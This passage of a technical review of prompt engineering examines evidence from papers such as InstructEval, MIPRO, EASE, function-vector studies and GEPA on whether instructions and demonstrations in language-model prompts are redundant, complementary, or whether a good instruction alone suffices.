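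All of this assumes that the instruction only helps select a task. If it also contains information the model needs to carry out the task, the table no longer applies.

### Demonstrations with random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested what models learn from demonstrations by giving them incorrect ones. They took 16 solved examples from classification and multiple-choice datasets and replaced each correct answer with a random one from the allowed set, so a positive film review could be labelled "negative". A model that learned the task from the pairing of questions and answers should have done much worse. Across six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, performance mostly fell by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

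Other kinds of damage to the demonstrations lowered scores more. Replacing the questions with sentences from an unrelated source reduced scores by 3 to 16 points in most setups. Using random English words as the answers reduced them by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted answers directly. When Min and colleagues removed the question-and-answer layout, the demonstrations were hardly better than no demonstrations. Scores rose little beyond eight demonstrations, whether the labels were right or random.

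Instructions, like demonstrations, can describe the allowed answers and the layout, and Min and colleagues think that the two "largely have the same role". This was an untested hypothesis, and later work on models' internal components disputes it. Min and colleagues also disagreed with Reynolds and McDonell about which of the two to drop, because they consider demonstrations the least ambiguous way to specify a task.

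The random-label result is easy to overread because it is an average, and one model lost nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial sentences. Random labels are also a mild form of misinformation, since they do not point consistently to any other task. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) instead swapped the labels systematically, so that every positive review was labelled "negative" and vice versa, but kept the instruction to perform the ordinary classification. Over eight datasets, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 69.5% with no demonstrations, 79.3% with eight correct ones and 52.8% with eight swapped ones. On film reviews, about half of its answers followed the swapped labels.

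So models do use the pairing of questions and answers. The Bayesian account can explain this, because swapped labels are evidence for a different task, though one with a low prior. It cannot easily explain a model learning a task it did not know. *MatheMagic* (2025) tested models on arithmetic with altered rules, such as swapping addition and multiplication, and models had to infer the change from examples alone. On questions where the alteration changes the answer, no model scored above 0.4% without examples, but Qwen2.5 72B reached 44.1% with 512 examples.

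One could still describe this as recombining operations the model had already learned. But even with 512 examples, the model was wrong more than half the time on a task whose rule fits in one sentence. An instruction stating that rule would probably help a lot, with or without the examples.

### InstructEval

*InstructEval*, by Ajith, Pan and colleagues (2023), is the most direct early test of whether instructions matter once demonstrations are present. It compares seven ways of choosing an instruction, using 13 openly available models with 1.1 to 20 billion parameters on nine tasks. Two of these ignore the task, with either no instruction or a generic one such as "Complete the following task:". Two represent what people write by hand, using instructions from the public collection PromptSource and ChatGPT paraphrases of them. The other three are automatic. One picks the paraphrase that the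 model predicts best, another is APE, and the third, RLPrompt, builds a prompt using reinforcement learning.

Raw accuracy varies far more between models than between instructions, so Ajith and colleagues compare each instruction with the average for the same model and task:

relative gain = 100 × (x − μ) / μ

Here x is the model's accuracy with one method and μ is its mean accuracy over all methods. If a model averages 60% and scores 63% with a particular instruction, the relative gain is 5%. The *mean relative gain* averages this over the 13 models. In the table below, "spread" is the difference between the highest and lowest mean relative gain for a task.

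| Task | Best without demonstrations | Spread | Best with demonstrations | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | PromptSource | 21.4 | Generic | 20.6 |
| ANLI | PromptSource | 5.2 | Least surprising | 0.5 |
| BoolQ | None | 4.4 | None | 1.7 |
| IMDB | PromptSource | 7.9 | Paraphrase | 1.4 |
| Emotion | PromptSource | 10.4 | None | 12.7 |
| HellaSwag | None | 4.1 | RLPrompt | 0.5 |
| CosmosQA | None | 9.4 | None | 2.3 |
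| TriviaQA | PromptSource | 22.9 | None | 0.8 |
| NQ-Open | PromptSource | 47.8 | PromptSource | 1.1 |

The hand-written PromptSource instructions worked best on six of the nine tasks when the prompt had no demonstrations, but once demonstrations were added, omitting the instruction or using a generic one worked best on five. Ajith and colleagues conclude that it may be best to leave the instruction out of a prompt that has demonstrations.

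The win count is weak support for that advice. On seven of the tasks, the winner with demonstrations was less than 1.5% above average, so chance may largely explain which method won. The sharp fall in the spread on those seven tasks is better evidence, and the task-location account predicts it. Part of the fall may come from measuring gains relative to the mean, because demonstrations usually raise the mean, and one percentage point is a 10% gain on a mean of 10 but only a 2% gain on a mean of 50. This would exaggerate the change most on tasks where models score very low without demonstrations, but it could hardly explain a drop from 47.8 to 1.1 by itself.

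Results on AG News (sorting news stories by topic) and Emotion (classifying tweets) don't fit this view. APE's instructions for AG News were 15.6% below average without demonstrations and 15.4% below with them. If demonstrations made the instruction redundant, a bad instruction should have become nearly harmless. On Emotion, the PromptSource instructions went from 5.1% above average to 4.4% below it when demonstrations were added, which looks more like interference than redundancy.

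Even the "no instruction" prompts kept short labels such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:", much like the bare layout that worked so well for Reynolds and McDonell. These labels nearly name the task, so the experiment shows that a fuller description adds little to a prompt that already has labels and demonstrations.

### Models trained to follow instructions

The main objection to InstructEval is that all 13 models it tested were base models, without instruction tuning. A model that makes poor use of an instruction will do about as well without it. The results by model size partly answer this objection. On classification tasks without demonstrations, the spread between instructions was larger for models with at least 6 billion parameters than for smaller ones (9.8 against 5.9). With demonstrations, it was smaller (2.9 against 7.2). So the larger models did respond to instructions, and demonstrations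 still removed most of the difference between instructions. But these models were small by current standards, and their size does not make up for the lack of instruction tuning.

Instruction tuning changes how useful the instruction and the demonstrations are. In *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025) weakened the effect of instruction tuning in several families of models. The resulting models did better on a benchmark that uses demonstrations and worse at following instructions. InstructEval's results for base models therefore do not necessarily hold for a 2026 assistant.

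In *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, Lim and Lim (2025) tested instruction-tuned models on MMLU questions with and without an instruction of the form "Pick the correct option (A, B, C, or D). Respond with only the letter." Without demonstrations, removing the instruction lowered the scores of 17 models by an average of 1.9 points when the options had numbers, 5.7 when they had letters and 10.8 when they had Roman numerals. The loss for letters was not statistically significant because the effect varied so much between models. One Qwen model lost 33 points and another gained 15.

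Much of this loss may come from answers in the wrong form, because the scoring accepted only the exact label. The small loss with numbered options suggests that a multiple-choice question already makes the task fairly obvious. Lim and Lim also added three demonstrations to the instruction and found no significant average gain. They did not test demonstrations without the instruction, so their results don't show whether demonstrations could have replaced it.

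Closer evidence comes from models trained for a particular job. *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling* (2025) describes versions of Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B trained to label parts of sentences, using prompts that contained demonstrations. Versions trained without an instruction did worse, but the gap narrowed as the number of demonstrations grew. On one task with 27 possible labels, the versions trained without the instruction did better when the prompt had ten demonstrations. The researchers suspect that the long instruction made it harder for the model to use the rest of the prompt. De Wynter, in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (2025), similarly reports that accuracy becomes insensitive to prompt style as the number of demonstrations grows.

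*The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) notes that a description alone sometimes does nearly as well as demonstrations, but that combining them often improves results further. When it does, the two are complements only in the weak sense, but the description is not fully redundant.

### When the instruction contains more than the name of the task

In the worked example, the instruction could only favour one of two tasks. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) extends the Bayesian account to instructions that can be more or less specific. In its model, a task is a list of d unknown numbers that turn inputs into outputs, and each demonstration is one noisy input-output pair. A description is an estimate of the d numbers with precision c, the inverse of its variance. Its worth is the number of extra demonstrations that would reduce the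 error by the same amount.

If little else is known about the task, a reliable description is initially worth about c + d + 1 demonstrations. With d = 5 and c = 100, it is worth 106 demonstrations at the start and still worth 103 after 100 have been given, so three or four demonstrations are far too few to replace it.

Demonstrations can even make a description more valuable. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the description is about some other task. At the start, it is worth only 4.7 demonstrations, because the best predictor must allow for that chance. After 100 demonstrations it is worth 83.5, because the demonstrations have made it fairly clear whether the description is about the right task.

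But a description can be worth many demonstrations and still improve the score only slightly. Nguyen and colleagues also consider a description that covers three of the five numbers. Its worth rises from 3.2 demonstrations at the start to 44 after 100. By their formulas, it cuts the expected squared error from 50 to 20 at the start, and from roughly 0.053 to 0.036 after 100 demonstrations. At that point the description is still far from redundant as information, although removing it would barely change the error in absolute terms.

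They then tested whether language models use descriptions this well. Each prompt listed a few numbers drawn at random around an unknown mean and asked for the next one. The description was an added sentence giving an estimate of the mean and its standard deviation. For an ideal Bayesian predictor, the most precise descriptions would be equivalent to about 35 demonstrations. For each of the five models run without reasoning, they were equivalent to less than a third as many. With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal predictor.

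Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found something similar with biased coins. Models updated on the flips in a broadly Bayesian way, but the flips outweighed an explicit statement of the bias. The fit to Bayes' rule is loose, though. In another coin-flip test, *BayesBench* (2026), larger models often became far too confident as the flips accumulated. A model that became similarly overconfident about which task it had been given would settle on one after too few demonstrations, and the instruction would lose its influence sooner than in the worked example.

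This suggests a second explanation for results like InstructEval's. The instruction may have seemed redundant partly because the models made little use of it, even when it contained information missing from the demonstrations. The number-guessing task is artificial, and few real instructions include a standard deviation, so it is uncertain how far this applies to ordinary prompts. Still, the redundancy view is more plausible for instructions that do little more than name a familiar task than for those that state something a few demonstrations would probably miss, such as a rule for rare cases.

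## The view that each supplies what the other cannot

A third view is that instructions and demonstrations normally carry different information, so neither can replace the other. Instructions can state rules and exceptions, while demonstrations show what is awkward to put into words, such as an answer's format, its level of detail and how to work towards it.

One task described below uses the rule "if the answer is a date, end it with 'Peace!', and never do so otherwise". An instruction can state the whole rule in one sentence. A demonstration with the answer "1969 Peace!" fits the rule, but it also fits a rule about numbers or about questions that begin with "when", and it cannot show that other answers must not end with "Peace!". Conversely, an instruction to "reason briefly" could mean one line or ten, and a single solved example shows which is intended.

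If this view is right, optimising both the instruction and the demonstrations should work better than optimising only one, and which one helps more should depend on the task. An instruction that contains rules should also keep most of its value when demonstrations are added, which the redundancy view does not predict.

### How MIPRO searches for both at once

Much of the evidence comes from MIPRO, an optimiser for programs that call a language model several times. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*. One of their programs answers trivia questions by writing a search query, reading the retrieved Wikipedia passages, writing a second query and then answering. Each stage has its own prompt, but the user has correct answers only for the final output, and these don't show which stage caused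 a mistake.

MIPRO has three steps:

1. It runs the program on training questions and keeps the full record of each run that ends in a good answer. This is bootstrapping again, except that one successful run supplies a demonstration for every stage. MIPRO groups these into candidate sets.
2. A second model, usually GPT-3.5, writes candidate instructions for each stage. Its prompt includes a summary of the training data, a summary of the program's code, some bootstrapped demonstrations and a tip, such as to be creative or to describe a high-stakes scenario. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues call this *grounding*.
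3. MIPRO picks an instruction and a demonstration set for each stage, scores the program on a small random batch of training questions, and updates a statistical model of which choices do well together. That model guides the next pick. At intervals, MIPRO runs the combination with the best average so far on the whole training set, and at the end it returns the best combination tested this way.

The third step is a form of Bayesian optimisation, needed because there are too many combinations to test them all. The trivia program has two prompts, each with 30 candidate instructions and 30 candidate demonstration sets, which gives 810,000 combinations. The budget allowed about 300 small batches. Because MIPRO scores instructions and demonstrations together, it can find an instruction that works well with particular demonstrations even if another instruction is better without them.

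### What MIPRO found

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tested their optimisers on seven tasks, with Llama-3-8B as the model inside the programs. The table gives test scores averaged over five runs. The instructions come from a version of MIPRO without demonstrations, and the demonstrations come from random search. Each method had the same budget of evaluations on a given task, so the joint search's advantage did not come from extra evaluations.

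| Task | Unoptimised | Instructions only | Demonstrations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScoNe (logic puzzles with negation) | 69.1 | 71.5 | 75.4 | 79.4 |
| HotPotQA (trivia from two articles) | 36.1 | 36.8 | 45.8 | 46.4 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 25.3 | 33.1 | 37.2 | 39.0 |
| HotPotQA Conditional | 6.0 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 23.3 |
| Iris (identifying flowers) | 40.9 | 36.4 | 94.1 | 88.6 |
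| Iris with a misspelt prompt | 32.0 | 56.7 | 58.7 | 68.7 |
| Heart Disease (diagnosis) | 26.8 | 25.8 | 79.2 | 74.2 |

Optimised demonstrations beat optimised instructions on six of the seven tasks, which agrees with Wan and colleagues. The lead on ScoNe depends on the instruction optimiser, since a version of OPRO scored 76.1, slightly above random search. Optimising both together gave the highest score on five tasks, four of them by a clear margin, but the lead on HotPotQA is too small to count. On the other two tasks, the joint search scored about 5 points below demonstrations alone.

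Those two losses are small in absolute terms. The Iris test set has 75 flowers, so the gap there is about four flowers. MIPRO scored higher than random search on the Iris training data (98.4 against 95.2) but lower on the test data, which looks like overfitting.

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues suspect that the instructions helped little on Heart Disease because the seed instruction contained no diagnostic criteria and the optimiser could not work them out. A few simple rules about petal size nearly solve Iris, but nobody gave the model those rules either. In the run they print for the misspelt version of Iris, the best instruction asks the model to identify the flower in order to save a rare species from extinction. This instruction contains no botanical information, but it raised training accuracy from 34.7% to 45.3%. With demonstrations, the model reached 94.1% on the correctly spelt version.

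So the division between rules and format does not hold on Iris, where the demonstrations conveyed whatever the model needed to tell the species apart. It may be more accurate to say that an instruction can supply a rule its writer already knows, while demonstrations can supply a pattern that exists only in the data.

The Heart Disease scores also suggest that format accounts for much of what demonstrations add. Guessing on this yes-or-no task would score about 50%, but the unoptimised program scored 26.8%, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. Outputs were limited to 150 tokens (word fragments), so the model may sometimes have been cut off before it answered. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues argue that good demonstrations mostly convey successful reasoning, because scores varied a lot between demonstration sets. That may be true on other tasks, but here the program started well below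 chance and could gain a lot from format alone.

On ScoNe and HoVer, the demonstrations came from the stronger GPT-4o rather than Llama-3-8B itself. Part of their advantage on those tasks may therefore come from GPT-4o's reasoning, which the instructions could not convey in the same way.

### The task with conditional rules

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues built HotPotQA Conditional to test whether instructions matter most when a task has rules that a few examples cannot convey. It uses the HotPotQA questions but adds requirements for the form of the answer:

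| Kind of answer | Required form |
|---|---|
| Person | All lowercase |
| Place | No punctuation |
| Date | Ends with "Peace!", which no other answer may do |
| Anything else | All capitals |

This is the one task where optimised instructions beat optimised demonstrations, by 14.6 to 10.4. The test set has only 200 questions, but instructions also led on 200 development questions (20.3 to 15.0). Optimising both together scored 23.3. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues conclude that instruction optimisation matters most when a task has conditional rules that are not obvious to the model and that a limited number of demonstrations cannot express.

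The result supports that conclusion less strongly than it seems to, because the seed instruction already stated all four rules and the demonstrations-only prompts also contained them. The experiment therefore compares rewording the rules with illustrating them. It does not show how well demonstrations convey the rules on their own, which could be tested by removing the rules from the instruction and measuring how much of the score demonstrations recover.

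The search also found surprising instructions. In the run that Opsahl-Ong and colleagues show, the seed instruction scored 13.8 on the training questions. A rewording that kept all four rules and added a story about a live trivia competition scored 18.6. The winning instruction, which dropped most of the rules, scored 26.6. It specifies lowercase when the answer is a particular country's estimated GDP and capitals otherwise.

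This instruction is nonsensical, but it is a clever way to score points, because an answer in capitals satisfies the rule for "anything else" and, if it has no punctuation, the rule for places too. Llama-3-8B was apparently bad at choosing among four rules, and did better when told to follow one of them nearly all the time. The same run also changed the instruction for writing search queries, so the new answer rule may not account for all of the improvement. At least in this run, the optimised instruction's advantage did not come from stating rules and exceptions more clearly.

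Bootstrapping may have put demonstrations at a further disadvantage. A run becomes a demonstration only if its answer scores well, which here includes having the right form. If the model seldom writes "Peace!" when the answer is a date, the pool will contain few demonstrations of dates, even though that is the rule that most needs illustrating. Hand-written demonstrations covering each kind of answer would avoid this problem.

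Even so, the joint score is by far the highest on this task. A more capable model might follow the four rules from the instruction alone, in which case neither optimisation would add much.

### EASE and the effect of adding an instruction

In *Prompt Optimization with EASE?*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2024) treat the instruction as one more item in a sequence of demonstrations. Their method, EASE, also searches over the order of the demonstrations, which can affect accuracy. Filling five places from 100 candidates gives 10 billion sequences if repeats are allowed, so EASE has to predict which ones are worth testing.

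An embedding model first turns a whole sequence E into a list of numbers, h(E), which changes if the order changes. A small neural network learns to predict validation accuracy from those numbers. EASE then tests the sequence with the highest value of

m(h(E)) + ν × σ(h(E))

where m is the predicted accuracy, σ is the network's uncertainty about it and ν sets how much the uncertainty counts. As in PromptAgent, the second term makes the search try options it knows little about. To save computation, EASE first discards sequences whose demonstrations look unlike the validation questions. After each test, the network trains on the new result.

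For the joint search, Wu and colleagues take an instruction from a list generated by a program such as APE and put it at the front of the sequence. The network can then learn which instructions suit which demonstrations.

They compared prompts for GPT-3.5 with and without this instruction on tasks where EASE had not already reached 100% accuracy. Accuracy rose on 13 of the 17 tasks, fell on three and stayed the same on one. The table shows some of the largest changes in each direction.

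| Task | Demonstrations only | With an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Second letter of a word | 53.3 | 100.0 |
| Category of a list of items | 30.0 | 56.7 |
| News topics with the labels swapped | 51.7 | 65.0 |
| Antonyms | 90.0 | 85.0 |
| Linear equation | 73.3 | 45.0 |

The first row illustrates what this view predicts. A person can state the rule in a few words, but GPT-3.5 often failed to infer it from five well-chosen words and their second letters. The news task is similar because an instruction can specify directly that the model must label world news as "Sports" and sports news as "Business".

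The linear equation task shows the opposite. The model receives pairs of numbers related by a formula such as y = −4x + 6, with about 10% of the available pairs corrupted, and has to find y for a new x. An instruction that gave the formula would make this easy, but a language model wrote the candidate instructions and could state the formula only if it had already worked it out. A wrong or vague instruction may have distracted GPT-3.5 from the numbers. The instruction was far more harmful in some runs than in others, with a standard error of 15 points over three runs.

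Five of the 13 gains are only 1.7 points. The accuracies look like multiples of 5% averaged over three runs, which suggests 20 validation questions, so a gain of that size would be one more correct answer in one of the three runs. These are also validation scores for the prompt that won the search, so they are probably too high in both columns. Because the comparison prompts had no instruction, the experiment measures the value of having an instruction rather than the value of optimising one.

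Wu and colleagues explain the gains by saying an optimised instruction can "significantly reinforce the information captured in the corresponding exemplars". In their example, the task was to pick out the animals from a list of words. The best instruction told the model to do exactly that, and accuracy rose from 88.3% to 100%. This explanation seems closer to the Bayesian account in the previous section, in which an instruction and demonstrations are two pieces of evidence for the same task, than to the view that each supplies different information. A joint score higher than either separate score is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

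Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned another model, Vicuna, on three of the tasks and repeated the search at intervals during training. At first, EASE beat random search by about 3 to 10 points, but the advantage shrank towards zero as training went on. If this result generalises, careful selection of demonstrations matters most on tasks the model has not yet learned well.

### Dividing a fixed budget

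In the fixed-budget experiment mentioned in the first section, Wan and colleagues optimised the instruction first, then used the best instruction to bootstrap demonstrations and searched over them. The table shows average test accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard when ProTeGi is used to optimise the instructions and mutation is used to search over the demonstrations.

| Evaluations for instructions | Evaluations for demonstrations | PaLM 2 | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
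|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0 | 70.81 | 72.72 |
| 16 | 16 | 73.98 | 78.64 |
| 8 | 24 | 76.41 | 77.36 |
| 0 | 32 | 72.92 | 75.77 |
| 32 | 32 | 77.29 | 79.01 |

Both ways of splitting the budget beat both extremes, and the better one came within a point of the last row, which used twice the budget. The pattern was the same with APE in place of ProTeGi. The scores in the first row are for ProTeGi's instructions with three random demonstrations, not for the instructions alone.

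Not all of these differences are convincing. On PaLM 2, the even split was only a point ahead of demonstrations alone, and its average rank across the tasks was nearly the same (3.15 against 3.17). The 8/24 split had a much clearer lead, which suggests that a short search for an instruction provides most of the benefit of a longer one.

Wan and colleagues' explanation of why the two parts work together rests on an example from a multi-step arithmetic task. PaLM 2 had to calculate

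((−4 + 5 − 4 − −6) × (−3 × −1 × 2 − −4))

which is 3 × 10, or 30. With an optimised instruction to work "in a structured manner", it explained each step in sentences but made a slip in the first bracket and answered 50. With optimised demonstrations and the seed instruction, it copied their terse style, rewrote the expression line by line without comment and answered −6. With both, it worked through headed steps and got 30. Test accuracy on the whole task was 62.5% with the instruction, 51.5% with the demonstrations and 75.0% with both.

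The combined prompt and the demonstrations-only prompt use different demonstrations. PaLM 2 wrote the one in the combined prompt while following the optimised instruction, so it already has the headed steps. Although the instruction seems to have supplied the explanations and the demonstration the accuracy, the instruction may have helped mainly by producing a better demonstration, as in *tracking_shuffled_objects*. The final prompt might have worked without the instruction.

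Another experiment by Wan and colleagues helps to separate these possibilities. To check that the order of the two searches did not matter, they reversed it on 11 tasks. They bootstrapped and chose the demonstrations under the seed instruction, froze them, and then optimised the instruction. An instruction found this way cannot have improved the demonstrations, so any gain must come from its effect in the final prompt.

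On Gemini 1.5 Flash, the reversed order averaged 86.97%, close to the 87.82% for the usual order. Wan and colleagues reasonably conclude that the order makes little difference. But demonstrations alone averaged 85.75% on the same tasks, so the instruction added only 1.2 points when it came second. All of that gain came from one task, *navigate*, which rose from 69% to 85%, while the other ten fell slightly on average.

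The Flash results are a small sample from one model that was already scoring near 100% on some of the tasks. On Gemini 1.0 Pro, the score on a task about identifying geometric shapes rose from 71.0% to 84.5% in the reversed order, so an instruction can help a great deal after the demonstrations are fixed, but the Flash results suggest that it often doesn't. Some of the benefit of optimising both parts probably comes from using one to produce the other. That is useful when building a prompt, but it doesn't mean that the finished prompt needs both because they carry different information.

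### Evidence from inside the models

One could try to settle this by looking inside a model. If an instruction and a set of demonstrations produce the same internal state, they probably convey the same thing, and Min and colleagues would be right to suggest that the two largely have the same role. Davidson and colleagues tested this with function vectors, the technique from *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) mentioned in the first section.

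A language model processes text in layers, each containing *attention heads*, which move information from earlier words to later ones. A function vector is a list of numbers built from the outputs of a few of these heads. It can push the model towards a task such as "give the capital" even if the prompt doesn't mention that task.

To extract one from demonstrations, a researcher proceeds as follows:

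1. Run the model on many prompts whose demonstrations show the task, keep the prompts it answers correctly, and record the average output of every head at the last word.
2. Make corrupted prompts by shuffling the answers, as in "Japan → Santiago; Chile → Paris; France → Tokyo; Egypt →". The task is no longer clear from these.
3. Run a corrupted prompt again, but replace the output of one head with its average from the first step. Measure how much the probability of the right answer, Cairo, goes up.
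4. Repeat this for every head and many tasks, and select the heads with the largest average effect.
5. For each task, add up the average outputs of the selected heads. The sum is the function vector.

The third step makes the method causal because it selects only heads whose output helps the model recover the right answer, not every head that is active during the task. In GPT-J, an older model, the ten heads with the largest effects were mostly in the early and middle layers.

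Davidson and colleagues adapted this method to instructions. They had a large Llama model write many instructions for each of about 50 simple tasks, such as translating a word or giving its antonym, and used the five that worked best. They replaced the shuffled answers with text of similar length and probability that was unrelated to the task, including random tokens, extracts from Wikipedia and instructions for other tasks. In the best models, adding one of the resulting vectors raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% on prompts with no instruction or demonstrations.

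Davidson and colleagues then compared the top 20 heads for instructions with the top 20 for demonstrations. The lists shared seven heads in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and four in the 8-billion-parameter ones, both before and after instruction tuning. They conclude that the two kinds of prompt use mostly different components.

The overlap of four to seven heads is at least ten times what chance would produce. The smaller models have 672 heads and the larger ones 1,024, so two random lists of 20 would share less than one head on average. The overlap may also understate how much the two mechanisms have in common. The top heads for demonstrations had average effects two to five times as large as those for instructions, and instructions seem to work through many heads with small effects. When many heads are nearly tied, chance partly decides which of them make the top 20.

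The overlap is also asymmetric. Davidson and colleagues built mixed vectors, choosing heads by their effect under one kind of prompt but recording their outputs under the other. Heads chosen with instructions usually captured a task from demonstrations better than heads chosen with demonstrations captured it from instructions. They take this as a sign that instruction following uses heads that play a minor part in learning from demonstrations.

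Their test of both vectors together, described in the first section, fits the idea that the vectors contain different information about the task. Using both usually helped more than using either alone, except in the 8-billion-parameter base model, where they seem to have chosen a poor layer for the intervention.

This evidence is less clear because adding the same vector twice, as a control, sometimes did about as well as the combination. This happened less often when the researchers used the best layer for each model, or when they tested a vector on the kind of prompt it did not come from, so added strength is probably not the whole explanation. The experiments do not establish how much of the benefit comes from strength and how much from different information. One way to find out would be to tune the strength of the single vectors and of the combination separately, then compare each at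 its best.

Even a clear result about function vectors would not settle how prompts behave. Two different sets of heads could convey the same information. The ordinary prompts that Davidson and colleagues scored contained either an instruction or demonstrations, so their study does not show how much a prompt would gain from having both. Function vectors are also only one way to look for a shared representation. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) describes *task vectors*, which come from the model's overall activity at a given layer rather than from selected heads. Task vectors might show more overlap between instructions and demonstrations.

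The choice of tasks matters most for this view. Naming a country's capital or a word's antonym requires only a short answer and involves no exceptions, so a brief instruction and ten demonstrations specify nearly the same thing. Davidson and colleagues also left out six classification tasks, including news topics and sentiment, because the instructions often didn't specify the form of the answer, which demonstrations make clear. According to this view, demonstrations should add the most on those tasks.

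## The view that a good instruction is enough

Most of the evidence for demonstrations comes from models that followed long instructions poorly, and from optimisers that relied on similar models to work out why a prompt had failed. Models have since improved at both tasks. If an instruction can now convey everything a model needs, demonstrations may only make the prompt longer. Results from the optimiser GEPA support this view, because it rewrites only instructions and has beaten a joint search over instructions and demonstrations. Several researchers have also reported that demonstrations lower the scores of reasoning models.

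### How GEPA rewrites an instruction

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, designed their optimiser to learn more from each run than a score. If a model writes code that doesn't compile, MIPRO learns only that the score was zero, while GEPA can also use the compiler's error message. The name is short for Genetic-Pareto. GEPA starts with a pool that contains only the seed prompt and repeats four steps:

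1. It picks a prompt from the pool and runs the program on a few training questions, recording the model's reasoning, its outputs and the results of any tools it used.
2. A scoring function returns a number for each answer and, where possible, written feedback, such as an error message or a list of the requirements the answer missed.
3. A language model reads the current instruction, the records and the feedback, works out what went wrong, and writes a new instruction. If the program has several prompts, GEPA changes one at a time.
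4. GEPA runs the same few questions with the new instruction. If the score goes up, the new prompt joins the pool and GEPA scores it on a separate validation set.

The first step uses three questions by default, according to DSPy's *GEPA in depth*. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

The "Pareto" in GEPA's name refers to how it picks a prompt to revise. Suppose the pool has three prompts, the validation set has four questions, and a correct answer scores 1.

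| Prompt | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

GEPA stops building on A because B does at least as well on every question and better on one. It keeps C, the worst prompt overall, because only C gets question 4 right. It then picks B or C to revise at random, in proportion to the number of questions on which each has the top score, so B has a 3/4 chance and C a 1/4 chance. A search that always revised the prompt with the highest total would never build on C, so its revised prompts might never get question 4 right.

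The resulting instructions can be much more informative than the seed. In HotPotQA, for example, the model writes a second search query after reading a summary of the first result. The seed instruction for this step only names the inputs and the output. GEPA's instruction explains that the first result usually covers only one of the things the question is about, so the new query should look for what is missing and not paraphrase the question. If the summary gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

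Wan and colleagues had found that many optimised instructions worked well because they included copied examples. Agrawal and colleagues say that GEPA's instructions, by contrast, often describe in detail how to do the task. This one does, although it also contains the sample query "Madeira archipelago population in 2011", which looks like a remnant of a training question.

### The six-task comparison

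Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with MIPROv2, a later version of MIPRO, on HotPotQA, HoVer and four other tasks. Of the other four, AIME-2025 and LiveBench-Math are sets of mathematics problems, IFBench checks whether answers satisfy precise constraints, and PUPA tests whether a system can delegate work to another model without revealing private information. The table gives average scores over all six tasks and includes the instruction optimiser TextGrad.

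| Optimiser | Demonstrations in the prompt | GPT-4.1 Mini | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (seed prompt) | No | 53.03 | 45.23 |
| MIPROv2 | Yes | 58.67 | 47.84 |
| TextGrad | No | 59.14 | not tested |
| GEPA | No | 65.22 | 54.85 |

GEPA scored higher than MIPROv2 on every task with both models, but over 40% of its total gain on GPT-4.1 Mini came from HotPotQA, where it raised the score from 38 to 69. AIME-2025 has only 30 problems, so GEPA's 8-point lead over MIPROv2 on it amounts to two or three problems. Both models date from spring 2025 and were small even then.

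Agrawal and colleagues also repeated Wan and colleagues' measurement of the generalisation gap and got the opposite result, with a smaller gap for GEPA's instructions than for prompts containing optimised demonstrations. They attribute the difference to better models and GEPA's design. The way GEPA splits its data probably matters a great deal. It learns from failures in one part of the training data and scores its prompts on another, so copying answers into the instruction doesn't raise its validation score. Wan and colleagues' version of ProTeGi used the same questions for both. The separation is easy to lose, because DSPy's version of GEPA reuses the training questions for validation if the user doesn't supply a second set.

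GEPA's prompts were also up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's. This matters most in programs with long inputs, where even one demonstration can add many tokens.

When Agrawal and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 Mini the unchanged instructions that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B, it averaged 62.03, about 3 points less than with its own GEPA instructions but more than with the MIPROv2 prompts optimised for it. Instructions that carry over to another company's model probably contain real information about the task, unlike phrases such as "Take a deep breath", whose effect seems to depend heavily on the model.

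### How much of GEPA's lead comes from leaving out demonstrations

Probably none of GEPA's lead of 6 or 7 points over MIPROv2 comes from leaving out demonstrations. When Agrawal and colleagues ran MIPROv2 on GPT-4.1 Mini without demonstrations, its average score fell slightly, to 57.14. GEPA also searches differently and uses different feedback, and these differences could easily account for the lead.

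An experiment in the GEPA paper shows how much the search matters. On Qwen3 8B and four of the tasks, it kept GEPA's method of rewriting instructions but changed the rule for picking the next prompt to revise. Always revising the best prompt so far gave an average score of 54.89, and beam search, which ProTeGi uses, gave 53.95, compared with 61.28 for GEPA's usual rule. MIPROv2 averaged 55.11 on the same four tasks, so with a simpler search, instructions written from detailed feedback did no better than MIPROv2's mixture of instructions and demonstrations.

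In the two-by-two grid, GEPA produces a much higher S(instruction only) but leaves S(both) unmeasured. Adding optimised demonstrations to a GEPA instruction might gain nothing or 10 points, and either result would be compatible with GEPA outperforming MIPROv2. Showing that a good instruction is enough would require testing it with the demonstrations added.

There appears to be no published score for a GEPA instruction with optimised demonstrations added, though the experiment would be simple to run because GEPA replaces a program's instructions and leaves any demonstrations as they were. DSPy's documentation suggests pairing GEPA with a demonstration optimiser when both parts need work, but gives no scores for the combination. Its page on the tool for chaining optimisers cites a Databricks case study in which GEPA and fine-tuning together beat either alone, but that combination did not include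 a demonstration optimiser.

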